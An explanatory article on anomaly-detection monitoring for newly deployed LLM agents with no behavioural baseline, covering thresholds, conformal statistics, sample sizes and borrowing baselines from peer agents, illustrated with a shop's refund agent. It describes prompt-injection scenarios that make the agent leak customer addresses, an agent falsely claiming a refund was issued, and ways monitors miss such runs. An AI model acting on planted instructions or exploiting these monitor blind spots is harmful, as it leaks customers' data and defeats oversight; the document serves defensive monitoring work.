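# Monitoring New AI Agents Before They Have a Behavioural Baseline

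## What a behavioural baseline is and why a new agent lacks one

A *behavioural baseline* describes how an AI agent normally behaves. A monitoring system computes it from records of the agent's past work, compares new work with it, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. The description may be statistical (four tool calls per task, give or take one or two) or closer to a rule (a refund always follows an order lookup). Both kinds require past records, and a new agent has none. The *cold start* is the period in which a monitor has too few records of an agent to build a reliable baseline.

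An *agent* here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a web browser. Suppose an online shop starts using one to answer customers. It has three tools, one to search the shop's database, one to issue refunds and one to send email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, then the refund rules, refunds £30 and emails a confirmation. This is a *run*, one attempt by an agent at one task. If the customer then asks about a late parcel and a wrong invoice in the same conversation, the three runs form a *session*.

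The recorded steps of a run are its *trace*, also called a trajectory. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines a trace as a sequence of steps, each made up of the name of the tool, the arguments the agent gave it, and what the tool returned. In the first step of the kettle run, these are the lookup tool, an order number and the order record. Logs can hold much more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists timing, cost, the agent's written plans and its permissions among what logging systems capture.

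A *monitor* is a system that reads traces and flags some of them for review or blocking. It has to look for two kinds of bad run. In the first, an attacker hides a line in a complaint telling the agent to collect other customers' addresses and email them to an outside account. This is *prompt injection*, instructions in content the agent reads that can make it pursue another party's goal. In the second, the agent fails without any attacker involved, for example by telling the customer that the refund is on its way and never issuing it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure because the run ends with a fluent reply and no error.

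### How a baseline monitor works

The designer first picks features, the measurable properties of a run. The simplest are counts of the agent's calls to each tool. Abbasi and colleagues also use features that don't depend on which tools were called, such as the length of the trace and the share of calls that write something, and they feed the order of the calls to a neural network that processes sequences. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, adds the time between calls and how much the arguments vary. Naagarajan and Streif compare the text of a run with the text of good runs. They also record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to produce its output) just before each action.

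An operator can build a baseline only from data it can access. A company that rents its model from a provider normally sees text and tool calls but not activations. *TraceAegis* (2025), a monitor designed for operators who cannot see an agent's prompts or reasoning, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a network gateway can collect.

Next the monitor summarises past runs. Suppose that by autumn the shop has 500 runs that staff have checked and found good. These form the *reference set*, the runs presumed good that the monitor uses to compute the baseline and the alarm level. Across them the agent averaged 4 tool calls, 2 database lookups and 1 email per run, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 1.4, 1 and 0.5.

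Now a customer's message arrives with a planted instruction, and the agent makes 11 calls, including 8 lookups and 2 emails. These counts are 5, 6 and 2 standard deviations from their averages. The monitor can combine the three distances into an *anomaly score*, which measures how far a run is from the baseline, by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This run scores about 4.7, and the kettle run scores 0. Naagarajan and Streif apply the same formula to thousands of activations instead of three counts, score every step, and give the run its highest step score. One weakness of the formula is that it counts the extra lookups twice, once as lookups and once as calls. Shavit uses the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for features that rise and fall together.

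The last ingredient is the *threshold*, the anomaly score above which the monitor flags a run. Naagarajan and Streif choose what share of good runs they are willing to flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold so that only this share of the reference runs scores above it. With 500 reference runs, about 50 score above the threshold, but with only five, 10% is half a run, so no threshold can flag exactly that share. A *strict* threshold (also called conservative) is a low one, which flags more runs. Tightening the threshold means lowering it, and relaxing it means raising it.

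### Counting a monitor's errors

Say the monitor scores 1,000 new runs, of which 20 are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All runs | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good runs that it flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are bad, 16 of 114, or 14%. Staff who review the flagged runs will find about six good runs for every bad one.

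Precision depends on how common bad runs are. If π is their share of all runs, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

If bad runs rise from 2% to 20% of the total, the precision of the same monitor at the same threshold rises from 14% to 67%. Published results may therefore show higher precision than a monitor would achieve in real use. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and an organisation running agents would hope for far fewer.

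*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bad run scores above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC has to be calculated from the individual scores, because the table above is compatible with any value from 0.72 to 0.98. It does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing features. On simulated airline and retail customer service, Naagarajan and Streif got 0.787 from activations, 0.640 from transcript length and 0.551 from text similarity. However, AUROC is a poor guide to the alarms staff will face. One detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at a 2% attack rate.

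### Four ways of being new

The shop's agent on Monday morning is a *new agent*, and its reference set is empty. The shop may have traces of other agents, test runs from before the launch, or records of how human staff handled refunds, but none of these show how this agent behaves after launch. Once the agent is running, the shop can add only runs that somebody knows to be good. Of the model families that Naagarajan and Streif tried on the customer-service tasks, only Llama-3.1 succeeded often enough to supply a reference set.

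Some agents are also harder to characterise than others. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports how well coding agents' past behaviour predicts their next action. Predictions were right 82% of the time for Agentless, which follows a largely fixed procedure, but only 50% of the time for Claude-3.5, which chose its own steps. A monitor would probably need to observe more runs of an agent that chooses its own steps to learn its typical behaviour.

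For a *known agent with new tools or tasks*, part of the history still applies. If the shop adds a tool in June for changing delivery addresses, the monitor can still use its data on refunds and emails but has none on address changes. Abbasi and colleagues measure the gap by *tool coverage*, the share of an agent's tool calls that use tools seen when the detector was trained. A run of five calls, one of them to the new tool, has a coverage of 80%. Their simplest detector counts calls to each known tool, so it records a run that uses only unfamiliar tools as a row of zeros, whatever the agent did.

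Even an agent with familiar tools can behave in unfamiliar ways. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 20 models, tracked agents as their working environment changed. Agents averaged 10.72 tool rounds (turns with at least one tool call) per task before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected, and 11.21 by the fourth. A monitor that scores runs by their length would therefore produce higher scores right after a change, even without an attack.

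When an agent gets a *new model version*, its whole record remains, but that record may describe behaviour the agent no longer shows. This case is the easiest to miss because the provider can change the model without the shop changing its own code, prompts or tools. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build software-engineering agents, said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve".

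An agent's behaviour can change a lot from one model release to the next. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, GPT-5.4 consulted its records of earlier tasks 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 consulted them 6.41 times, although both made similar numbers of calls to the environment. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) also found that the commands agents use change between releases, even when the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) stays the same.

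A behavioural baseline may not carry over when an agent's model is updated. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, successful runs took 46 tool calls with Claude 4.6 and 69 with Claude 4.7, while failed runs with Claude 4.6 took 60. A run-length baseline built on the older version would therefore place a typical success by the newer one further from normal than a typical failure by the older. Some of the gap may come from the newer version succeeding at harder tasks, but a monitor that only counts calls cannot account for task difficulty.

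A monitor that uses earlier sessions already has a baseline when a *new session* starts. Some monitors instead build a fresh baseline inside each session, to notice a change partway through, such as another person taking over the account. Shavit compared the two designs on simulated users. The in-session version began scoring only at the twentieth event, so it was active for 10% of events in sessions of about 20 tool calls and 61% in sessions of about 51. The other version built its baseline from each user's 24 earlier harmless sessions, so it had one before the session opened. At the shop, a customer with one cracked kettle is gone after four calls, so an in-session baseline would never start scoring.

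### Older forms of the problem

The phrase "cold start" became familiar through recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) used it for the problem of recommending items nobody has rated, and noted that others already applied it to businesses that know almost nothing about their customers. They withheld every rating of 331 films and predicted each film's audience from its cast list, reasoning that a new film with familiar actors resembles films people have already seen.

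Computer security faced this problem earlier. Anomaly-based intrusion detection compares the activity of users and machines with profiles of their normal behaviour, and designs from the 1980s already included template profiles for newcomers. The standard description is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from NIST, the US standards agency. It gives the training period for a first profile as typically days and sometimes weeks, and warns that a short one misses rare but legitimate events. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files, for example, will probably set off an alarm if it did not run during the training period. The shop's agent will have the same problem the first time a supplier recalls a product and a hundred customers want refunds on one afternoon.

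*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), a framework for spotting suspicious logins, has a cold-start rule that holds back "never seen before" signals until an account has a minimum history, so that a new employee's first logins do not all look suspicious. This leniency toward newcomers may suit employees whom a company has vetted, but it is harder to defend for an agent that can send money.

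The main alternative to a baseline is to look for known bad patterns, which NIST calls signature-based detection. A signature for the shop might be a refund larger than the order, or an email to an address that appears in no customer record. Such a rule works from the agent's first run, but it catches only patterns that somebody has thought of. In NIST's example, a rule for an attachment called "freepics.exe" misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe". A baseline can catch an attack nobody has described, but it also flags harmless new behaviour. Agent monitors more commonly look for known patterns. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody specified, describes the dominant practice as human-written rules, or language models prompted to check for particular failures.

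### What an operator can do on the first day

The shop can borrow a baseline, for example from a returns agent it already runs. This is a form of *transfer*, which means using a baseline or detector built on some agents, tasks or tools to monitor others. The shop can also set a strict threshold and accept that staff will read many harmless runs in the first weeks. Or it can use a *fallback detector*, which works without any history of the monitored agent. Examples include signatures, a language model that judges each trace, and the main system in Shavit's paper, which uses the user's request to plan which tools the task should need and flags calls that depart from that plan. The shop can combine these approaches.

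Whatever stopgap the shop chooses, the runs from the first weeks accumulate and eventually become the agent's own reference set. *Contamination* is the presence of bad runs in that set. In 2007, NIST described the accidental inclusion of malicious activity in profiles as a common problem. Suppose that on Monday someone plants an instruction in the refund rules, which the agent reads on every run, telling it to copy an outside address on each confirmation email. If the stopgap misses this, two recipients per email will be normal by the time the shop computes a baseline. The monitor will then score the leaking runs close to zero, and it may not flag any run until the agent stops copying the outside address.

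## Theory: how many runs an alarm threshold needs

Suppose the shop's agent has been working for two days, and staff have checked 20 of its runs and found no problems. The monitor can score these runs, but someone has to choose the alarm threshold. The simplest rule is to flag any new run that scores higher than all 20. Statisticians can work out how many false alarms this rule will raise without knowing what the agent does or how the monitor computes its scores.

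### The average false-positive rate

Let n be the number of reference runs, and suppose we add one new good run. The calculation assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, and that the scores are continuous, so that no two runs tie. Each of the n + 1 runs then has the same chance of scoring highest, so the rule flags the new run with probability 1/(n + 1). With 20 reference runs, this is 1/21, or 4.8%.

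The 20 runs must be separate from the runs used to build the baseline. If the monitor computed its averages from the same 20 runs, they would lie closer to those averages than a new run does, and the new run would too often rank as the most unusual. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the good data in half, fitting the scoring function on one half and using the other to judge new cases. The sample sizes below count only the runs that the shop holds back for the threshold, so a new agent needs more runs in total.

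A *conformal p-value* extends the argument from the highest score to any rank:

p = (1 + number of reference runs that score at least as high as the new run) / (n + 1).

A run that scores higher than all 20 reference runs has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If two reference runs score higher, the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14. A good run gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, so a monitor that flags every run with p ≤ 5% has an average false-positive rate of at most 5%. However, with n reference runs, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with 20 reference runs and a 1% target will never flag anything. A 1% target requires at least 99 reference runs.

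The method works on language-model classifiers. *ConformalGuard* (2026) had models label emails as phishing or safe, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Conformal thresholds stayed within the target, while other ways of setting the threshold missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3 points with Claude. The test emails came from the same distribution as the emails used to set the threshold, which is the favourable case for the method.

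### The rate that one deployment gets

The 4.8% is an average over many imaginary shops, each with its own 20 runs. A real shop collects its 20 runs once and keeps using the threshold they produce. If those runs were unusually simple, the threshold will be too low, and staff will see extra false alarms until somebody changes it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) distinguishes validity on average from validity given the particular data that set the threshold.

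The spread between deployments has an exact formula. Rank all the good runs the agent could ever produce by their score. The shop's realised false-positive rate is greater than x only if none of its n reference runs came from the top x of this ranking. If the runs are independent, each one avoids the top x with probability 1 − x, so

P(realised rate > x) = (1 − x)ⁿ.

This is the Beta(1, n) distribution, and its mean is the 1/(n + 1) from before. For n = 20, setting (1 − x)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives x = 13.9%, so one deployment in twenty will have a false-positive rate above about 13.9%, nearly three times the average. About 36% of deployments will exceed 5%. An operator that launches twenty agents, each with its own 20 reference runs, should expect roughly one of them to exceed 13.9%, and won't know in advance which one.

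The formula generalises to lower thresholds. If the monitor flags runs that score above the j-th highest reference run, the realised rate follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution, with mean j/(n + 1). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works through the case of 30 reference scores and a 10% target, where the threshold is the third-highest score. The realised rate exceeds 15% with probability 0.15 and exceeds 20% with probability 0.04.

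The most important quantity is n times the target rate, which is roughly the number of reference runs above the threshold. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the realised rate shrinks with the square root of this product. With 1,600 reference runs, a 10% target is very unlikely to produce a realised rate above 12%. A 1% target, with only about 16 runs above the threshold, has about a one in thirty chance of producing a rate above 1.5%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compared 1,000 calibration points with 100 on synthetic data. With 100, the results varied so much that the average guarantee no longer usefully indicated what a single deployment would get.

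### Sample sizes for a chosen level of confidence

An operator who wants to be confident about its own deployment can turn the formula around. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The rule of flagging runs above all n reference runs meets both if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Highest acceptable rate | Runs needed for the average to meet it | Runs for 90% confidence | Runs for 95% confidence |
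|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

A handy approximation for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the rate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the same formula and the same figure of 59. (Their text swaps the 29 and the 45.)

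The result is much older than machine learning. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), Walter Shewhart, the originator of statistical quality control, said he needed "tolerance limits", and the statistician Samuel Wilks laid their foundations in 1941. A manufacturer measures a sample of parts and wants limits that contain, say, 95% of all the parts it makes. Wilks showed that, for any continuous distribution, two of the ordered sample measurements can serve as limits that contain at least that share with a stated probability.

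Nuclear engineers now use the one-sided version to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, note that as few as 59 simulations can be enough, but that the resulting limit tends to lie well above the true 95th percentile. The Beta formula shows that the highest of 59 scores exceeds 98.3% of the population on average, because the rule has to allow for unlucky samples. Overestimating how hot a reactor could get is a safe error, but a monitor with too high a threshold will miss some bad runs that a lower one would have caught, since it will flag only about 1.7% of good runs when the shop would have accepted 5%.

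More reference runs reduce this waste. With 93 runs, the shop can use the second-highest score and keep 95% confidence. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories, discusses when such a higher-rank estimate is necessary.

Even a large reference set needs the correction. Many teams set the threshold so that exactly the acceptable share of reference runs scores above it, as Naagarajan and Streif do with 10%. Tong and colleagues simulated this practice with a 5% limit on 1,000 data sets. Each had 1,000 points, about half from the class whose errors they wanted to limit. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%. With 500 held-back runs and a 10% limit, the usual practice leaves 50 runs above the threshold. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, a team should leave only 38. *Conformal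 Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) automates this choice by searching for the least cautious threshold that still meets the requested confidence.

### Why real runs count for less

All these figures assume that the reference runs are independent and that the future resembles them. Agents' runs often break both assumptions.

Repeated runs of the same task can add little information. Before the launch, the shop's testers might write six complaints and run the agent ten times on each. This produces 60 runs, one more than the 59 in the table. But if the ten runs on each complaint score almost the same, the shop has learned little more than six scores. Ramos and colleagues prove that when scores within a group are identical, the realised false-positive rate behaves as if n were the number of groups. In that case, the alarm's false-positive rate on new customer complaints will average 1/7, or 14%, when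 the shop expected 1/61, or 1.6%. One deployment in twenty will have a rate above 39%, when the shop expected that figure to be 4.9%.

Most repeated runs are similar rather than identical. Survey statisticians use a formula for this, in which m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten runs per complaint and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 runs provide about as much information as 16 independent runs. The formula describes averages, so it's only a rough guide to a threshold that depends on the highest score. Still, it shows that even moderate similarity between runs can greatly reduce the information they provide, and that an eleventh run on an old complaint adds much less than a first run on a new one.

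Sessions cause a similar problem. Three requests from one angry customer share the conversation so far and possibly the same wrong order number. Ramos and colleagues also simulated scores that each resembled the one before. When they set the threshold from 50 such scores and applied it to the next one, the realised rate varied more than the Beta formula predicts, and unusually high rates became more common. The effect weakened when the new score came later in the sequence. A careful operator would therefore count sessions or customers before counting runs.

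Steps within a run depend on each other even more closely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which presents a monitor for two-armed robots, handles this by scoring each trajectory by its highest-scoring moment, so only the trajectories have to be exchangeable. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead sets its threshold from the scores of individual steps in successful agent runs. That controls the share of good steps flagged rather than the share of good runs. If 5% of good steps exceed the threshold independently, a good run of ten steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one flagged step.

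The tasks can also change. In January the shop's customers return Christmas presents without order numbers, and the agent needs more lookups to find each purchase. Ramos and colleagues calculate that if scores are distributed like the absolute values of normally distributed errors, and their typical size grows by 10%, a 10% false-positive rate becomes about 13%. They found that the increase was almost the same with 50, 200 or 1,000 reference scores. Collecting more old runs therefore doesn't help, and the shop has to recompute the threshold from new ones.

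The monitor's verdicts are not independent, even if the reference runs are, because it compares every new run with the same reference set. This matters if the shop pools many p-values to check whether anything went wrong last week, because the standard way to pool them, Fisher's combination test, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three times as many new runs as reference runs, and both sets are large, a Fisher test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will raise one 20.5% of the time. They provide a correction, but the operator has to know that the test needs it.

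### From false alarms to precision

Even a false-positive rate that stays on target can overwhelm staff if bad runs are rare. If 1% of runs are bad, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of only 14%, because in 1,000 runs it flags 8 bad ones and about 50 good ones. The precision formula is easier to reason about as a ratio. With π again the share of bad runs,

flagged bad runs / flagged good runs = π / (1 − π) × recall / false-positive rate.

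Recall can't rise above 100%, so improving it from 80% adds at most a quarter to this ratio. Halving the false-positive rate doubles it.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the problem is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every such record needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

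Detecting a hijacked agent is easier when the monitor scores whole runs instead of single log records, because a hijacked run usually contains many harmless steps. The number of false alarms can still be a problem. In an example from *ConformalGuard*, a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers.

An operator also needs more reference runs when problems are rare. Suppose the shop wants at least half of its alarms to be real, and the monitor catches 80% of bad runs. If 1% of runs are bad, the false-positive rate must stay below about 0.8%, and the shop needs 370 good runs to be 95% confident of that. If 0.1% are bad, it needs about 3,740. With only 20 reference runs and 1% of runs bad, about 15% of alarms would be real at the average false-positive rate, and 5.5% at the unlucky rate of 13.9%.

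The shop could try to control precision directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which examines a batch of m runs together and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged runs below a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags those k runs. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, though again only on average over reference sets. The procedure doesn't help much during a cold start. With 20 reference runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so in a batch of 100 runs with q = 50% the procedure flags either at least ten runs or none. It would need at least 199 reference runs to be able to flag a single hijacked run in that batch.

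### Good runs cannot guarantee recall

The guarantees above were derived without any bad runs, so even a monitor that scored every run at random would satisfy them. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would catch 5% of attacks. Recall depends entirely on whether bad runs score higher than good ones. If a planted instruction makes the shop's agent send a refund confirmation to an attacker's address instead of the customer's, the agent may still make two lookups, one refund and one email. Whether it used 59 reference runs or 59,000, a baseline built on those counts would give this run a score of zero.

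*PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that warns of failures while an agent is still working, and shows how much recall can vary under the same false-positive limit. With a 10% limit, one setting reached 84% recall on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, and flagged 8.8% of good runs. Across all settings, recall was at most 25% on SkillsBench and 31% on TerminalBench. Of the 48 monitors tested at this limit, 25 never raised an alarm.

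Those monitors flagged nothing because too many good runs were tied at the highest risk level. The monitors sorted runs into only a few levels, and any threshold low enough to flag the highest one would have broken the 10% limit. Their false-positive rate and recall were both zero, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have thought they were working well.

To measure its monitor's recall, the shop needs examples of bad runs. Zwart recommends fixing the threshold first and then measuring the error rates that matter on a separate labelled set. If the shop stages 59 attacks and the monitor catches all of them, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. This assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the staged ones, but attackers have good reason to use attacks that differ from them.

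## Theory: borrowing a baseline from similar agents and tasks

The sample sizes above assume that the shop learns about a new agent only from that agent's own runs. Computer security researchers have long looked for ways to avoid waiting for that data. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) describes a system that compares activity on a computer with statistical profiles of its users, files and programs. New accounts and files need profiles too, and Denning considered three ways to provide them. A security officer could write each one by hand, the system could generate it when someone created the account or file, or the system could wait until the first use. Denning chose the last option, with the system generating the profile from a *template*.

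A template specified what to measure and which statistical test to apply. Its numbers were only initial values, so a newcomer's profile held almost no information about normal behaviour until the system recorded some activity. Denning's model also allowed profiles of whole classes of users, which is closer to borrowing a baseline. NIDES, a later system from SRI, kept profiles of users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. If a new accountant joins a group that has a profile, the monitor can compare the accountant's first login with that profile.

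### Peer groups

Companies use *user and entity behaviour analytics* software to spot stolen accounts and malicious employees, and much of it relies on peer groups. MITRE's *Job Function Access Pattern Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, describes grouping people by attributes such as job title or department and comparing each person's activity with the group's profile. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains how Sentinel, one such product, ranks each user's 20 closest peers. The ranking uses shared security groups and mailing lists, among other factors, and gives small groups more weight than large ones. Two people on a five-person payroll list are more likely to do similar work than two people on a list of all staff.

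Microsoft also documents separate flags for actions that are new for the user, uncommon among the user's peers, or uncommon in the whole organisation, and an alert rule can require more than one of them. This suits newcomers, because almost everything they do is new for them, but their colleagues have done most of it before. The rule in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* is less selective. It holds back novelty signals for newcomers, so it also hides a login from a place where no colleague has ever been.

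Peers can also be chosen by past behaviour. In *Plastic card fraud detection using peer group analysis* (2008), Weston, Hand and colleagues match each card account with others that have behaved similarly, and flag it if it later departs from the group. A new card has no behaviour to match, so this method can't help on the first day. Weston and colleagues also warn that it doesn't suit every account, and propose a measure of peer-group quality to find the accounts where it is most likely to work.

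The benefit of grouping may be modest. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) covers 27 days of logins by 7,504 employees of one company. The monitor predicted how many different machines a person would log in to in an hour, and flagged counts above a 99% limit. With one prediction for everybody, it flagged 1.10% of observations. Separate predictions for each hour of the week cut this to 0.70% without any groups. Adding both the login method and groups cut it to 0.60% when the groups came from personnel records, and to 0.57% with the best groups based on behaviour.

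Most of the reduction therefore came from knowing the time of day. The data had no attack labels, so nobody knows whether the alerts that disappeared were false. Hawryluk and colleagues present their approach as suited to new users, but they left out everyone with fewer than ten observations.

### Partial pooling

After five runs the shop knows a little about its new agent, and it would be wasteful to ignore either those runs or the peer group. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose the shop now runs a dozen agents and compares them by write calls per run, meaning calls that change something, such as a refund or an email. Let n be the number of runs the new agent has completed, s² the variance between runs of the same agent, and t² the variance between the long-run averages of different agents. Then

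estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × group mean, where w = n / (n + s²/t²).

The shop adds an agent for product recalls. The older agents have a group mean of 4 write calls per run, with s² = 16 and t² = 4, so s²/t² is 4. The recall agent averages 9 over its first 5 runs, because each recall involves many customers. At that point, w is 5/9 and the estimate is 6.8. If the agent still averages 9 after 50 runs, w is 50/54 and the estimate is 8.6.

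The ratio s²/t² can be read as the number of runs that would be as informative as the group's average. Here it is four, so when the agent has fewer than four runs of its own, its average is a less reliable guide than the group's. *Multilevel linear models*, a textbook chapter by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill, shows the same effect in radon measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota. The county with the highest average had data from only two houses. The average across counties counted for as much as about five measurements, so the model pulled that county's average most of the way back towards the others.

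Insurers use the same formula to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives it by minimising the expected squared error among linear estimates, which doesn't require a normal distribution. This is useful for counts of write calls, which can't be negative and probably have a long upper tail. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* uses the weight to pull each new user's login baseline towards the baseline for their role, but leaves the operator to choose the ratio. On real attacks, its detector had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.76 for two simpler methods. The experiment used a reduced version of the framework, so it is weak evidence about pooling.

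A shop with few agents will struggle to estimate t². One agent with a long history is enough to estimate s², but t² describes differences between agents, so a shop with only one established agent has to guess it. With three established agents whose averages come from a normal distribution, an estimate of t² = 4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 158. The group could then be worth anywhere from 15 runs to a tenth of a run.

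Repeated runs count for less than independent ones, as they did for thresholds. In this example, the 60 test runs that were worth about 16 independent ones should get a weight of 0.80. Using n = 60 would give 0.94, and the monitor would stop relying on the group too early.

### Why a borrowed baseline flags less

When an agent has no runs, its next run is uncertain for two reasons. Runs vary around the agent's average, and the average is itself unknown. The variance of the prediction is therefore s² + t², or 20 in the example. After n runs it is

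s² + 1 / (1/t² + n/s²),

which shrinks towards s² as the agent's average becomes clearer. The table follows the recall agent. The last column treats the counts as roughly normal and gives the threshold that 5% of good runs should exceed.

| Own runs | Estimated mean | Predictive standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.47 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.22 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 4.04 | 15.3 |

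An established agent known to average 4 write calls, with a standard deviation of 4, has a threshold of 10.6, which is lower than the new agent's threshold in the first row. If an attacker gets each agent to make 11 write calls, the monitor flags the established agent but not the new one. The gap between the thresholds is larger when agents vary more. If t² were 16, the new agent's threshold would be 13.3.

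If the shop left t² out of the calculation, it would use a threshold of 10.6 for every new agent and flag about 7% of their good runs on average, while believing the figure was 5%. Even the correct threshold of 11.4 flags 5% only on average across new agents. It flags 9% of good runs from an agent whose true average is 6 write calls, and 1% from one whose true average is 2.

Uncertainty about what is normal for a new agent makes an unusual run weaker evidence that something is wrong, so this uncertainty alone calls for a higher threshold. A lower threshold has to be justified by the harm a missed problem could do. If one hijacked run could cost the shop thousands of pounds and reading a harmless run takes a few minutes, it may be sensible to review every run with 8 or more write calls in the first month. The shop should treat this as a decision to accept more false alarms. If it instead gets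 the lower threshold by understating the variance, its predicted false-positive rate will be wrong and staff won't know how many alerts to expect.

### What the shop can borrow

The simplest thing to borrow is a threshold. The shop copies the threshold of 10.6 from an older agent's monitor. This works only if good runs of both agents have the same distribution of scores. The copied threshold would flag about 35% of the recall agent's good runs.

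Borrowing a feature distribution, meaning the averages and spreads used to set the threshold, takes more work, but the shop can update it. The shop can pool each feature separately, so the agent's own data may soon outweigh the group's for a stable feature such as emails per run, while the group's data still counts for more on an erratic one.

A trained detector can also carry over what it learned from examples of attacks, which the new agent's good runs can't supply. But a handful of good runs won't show much about where the detector goes wrong, and the detector still needs the kinds of inputs it was trained on. The simplest detector from Abbasi and colleagues, for example, would give the same score to every run that uses only unfamiliar tools.

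The shop could also attach the profile to a role or deployment rather than to a single agent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detection system that keeps baselines for services, jobs and containers (isolated packages of running software) as well as for people. It flags, for example, a service that sends data to a new destination. For code in containers, it looks for new combinations of job, action and program, so a new container running an existing job would not have to start without a baseline.

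A profile of "refunds at this shop" would also still apply after a change of model. It could record the usual refund amounts and the addresses that confirmations go to, whichever agent did the work. This is probably the best option for facts about the business, which a model update shouldn't change. It is less useful for an agent's habits, such as how many lookups it makes, because if three agents share a profile, misbehaviour by one has to stand out against the variation among all three.

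### Which agents count as similar

The shop can apply the pooling formula to any group of agents. On the first day, it can match agents only on what it knows without watching them, such as their model, tools, task and permissions.

These criteria matter for different features. The model version affects how many steps an agent takes, as it did for the two versions of Claude in *TensorBench*, so the baseline for run length should come from agents on the same version where possible. The choice and order of tools depend more on the task. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, which helps in deciding whose runs to review, but they are a poor guide to normal behaviour. One agent with permission to send email might send a single message a day and another a thousand. It would make sense to borrow the baseline for each feature from a different group, although this leaves fewer agents in each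 group and makes t² harder to estimate.

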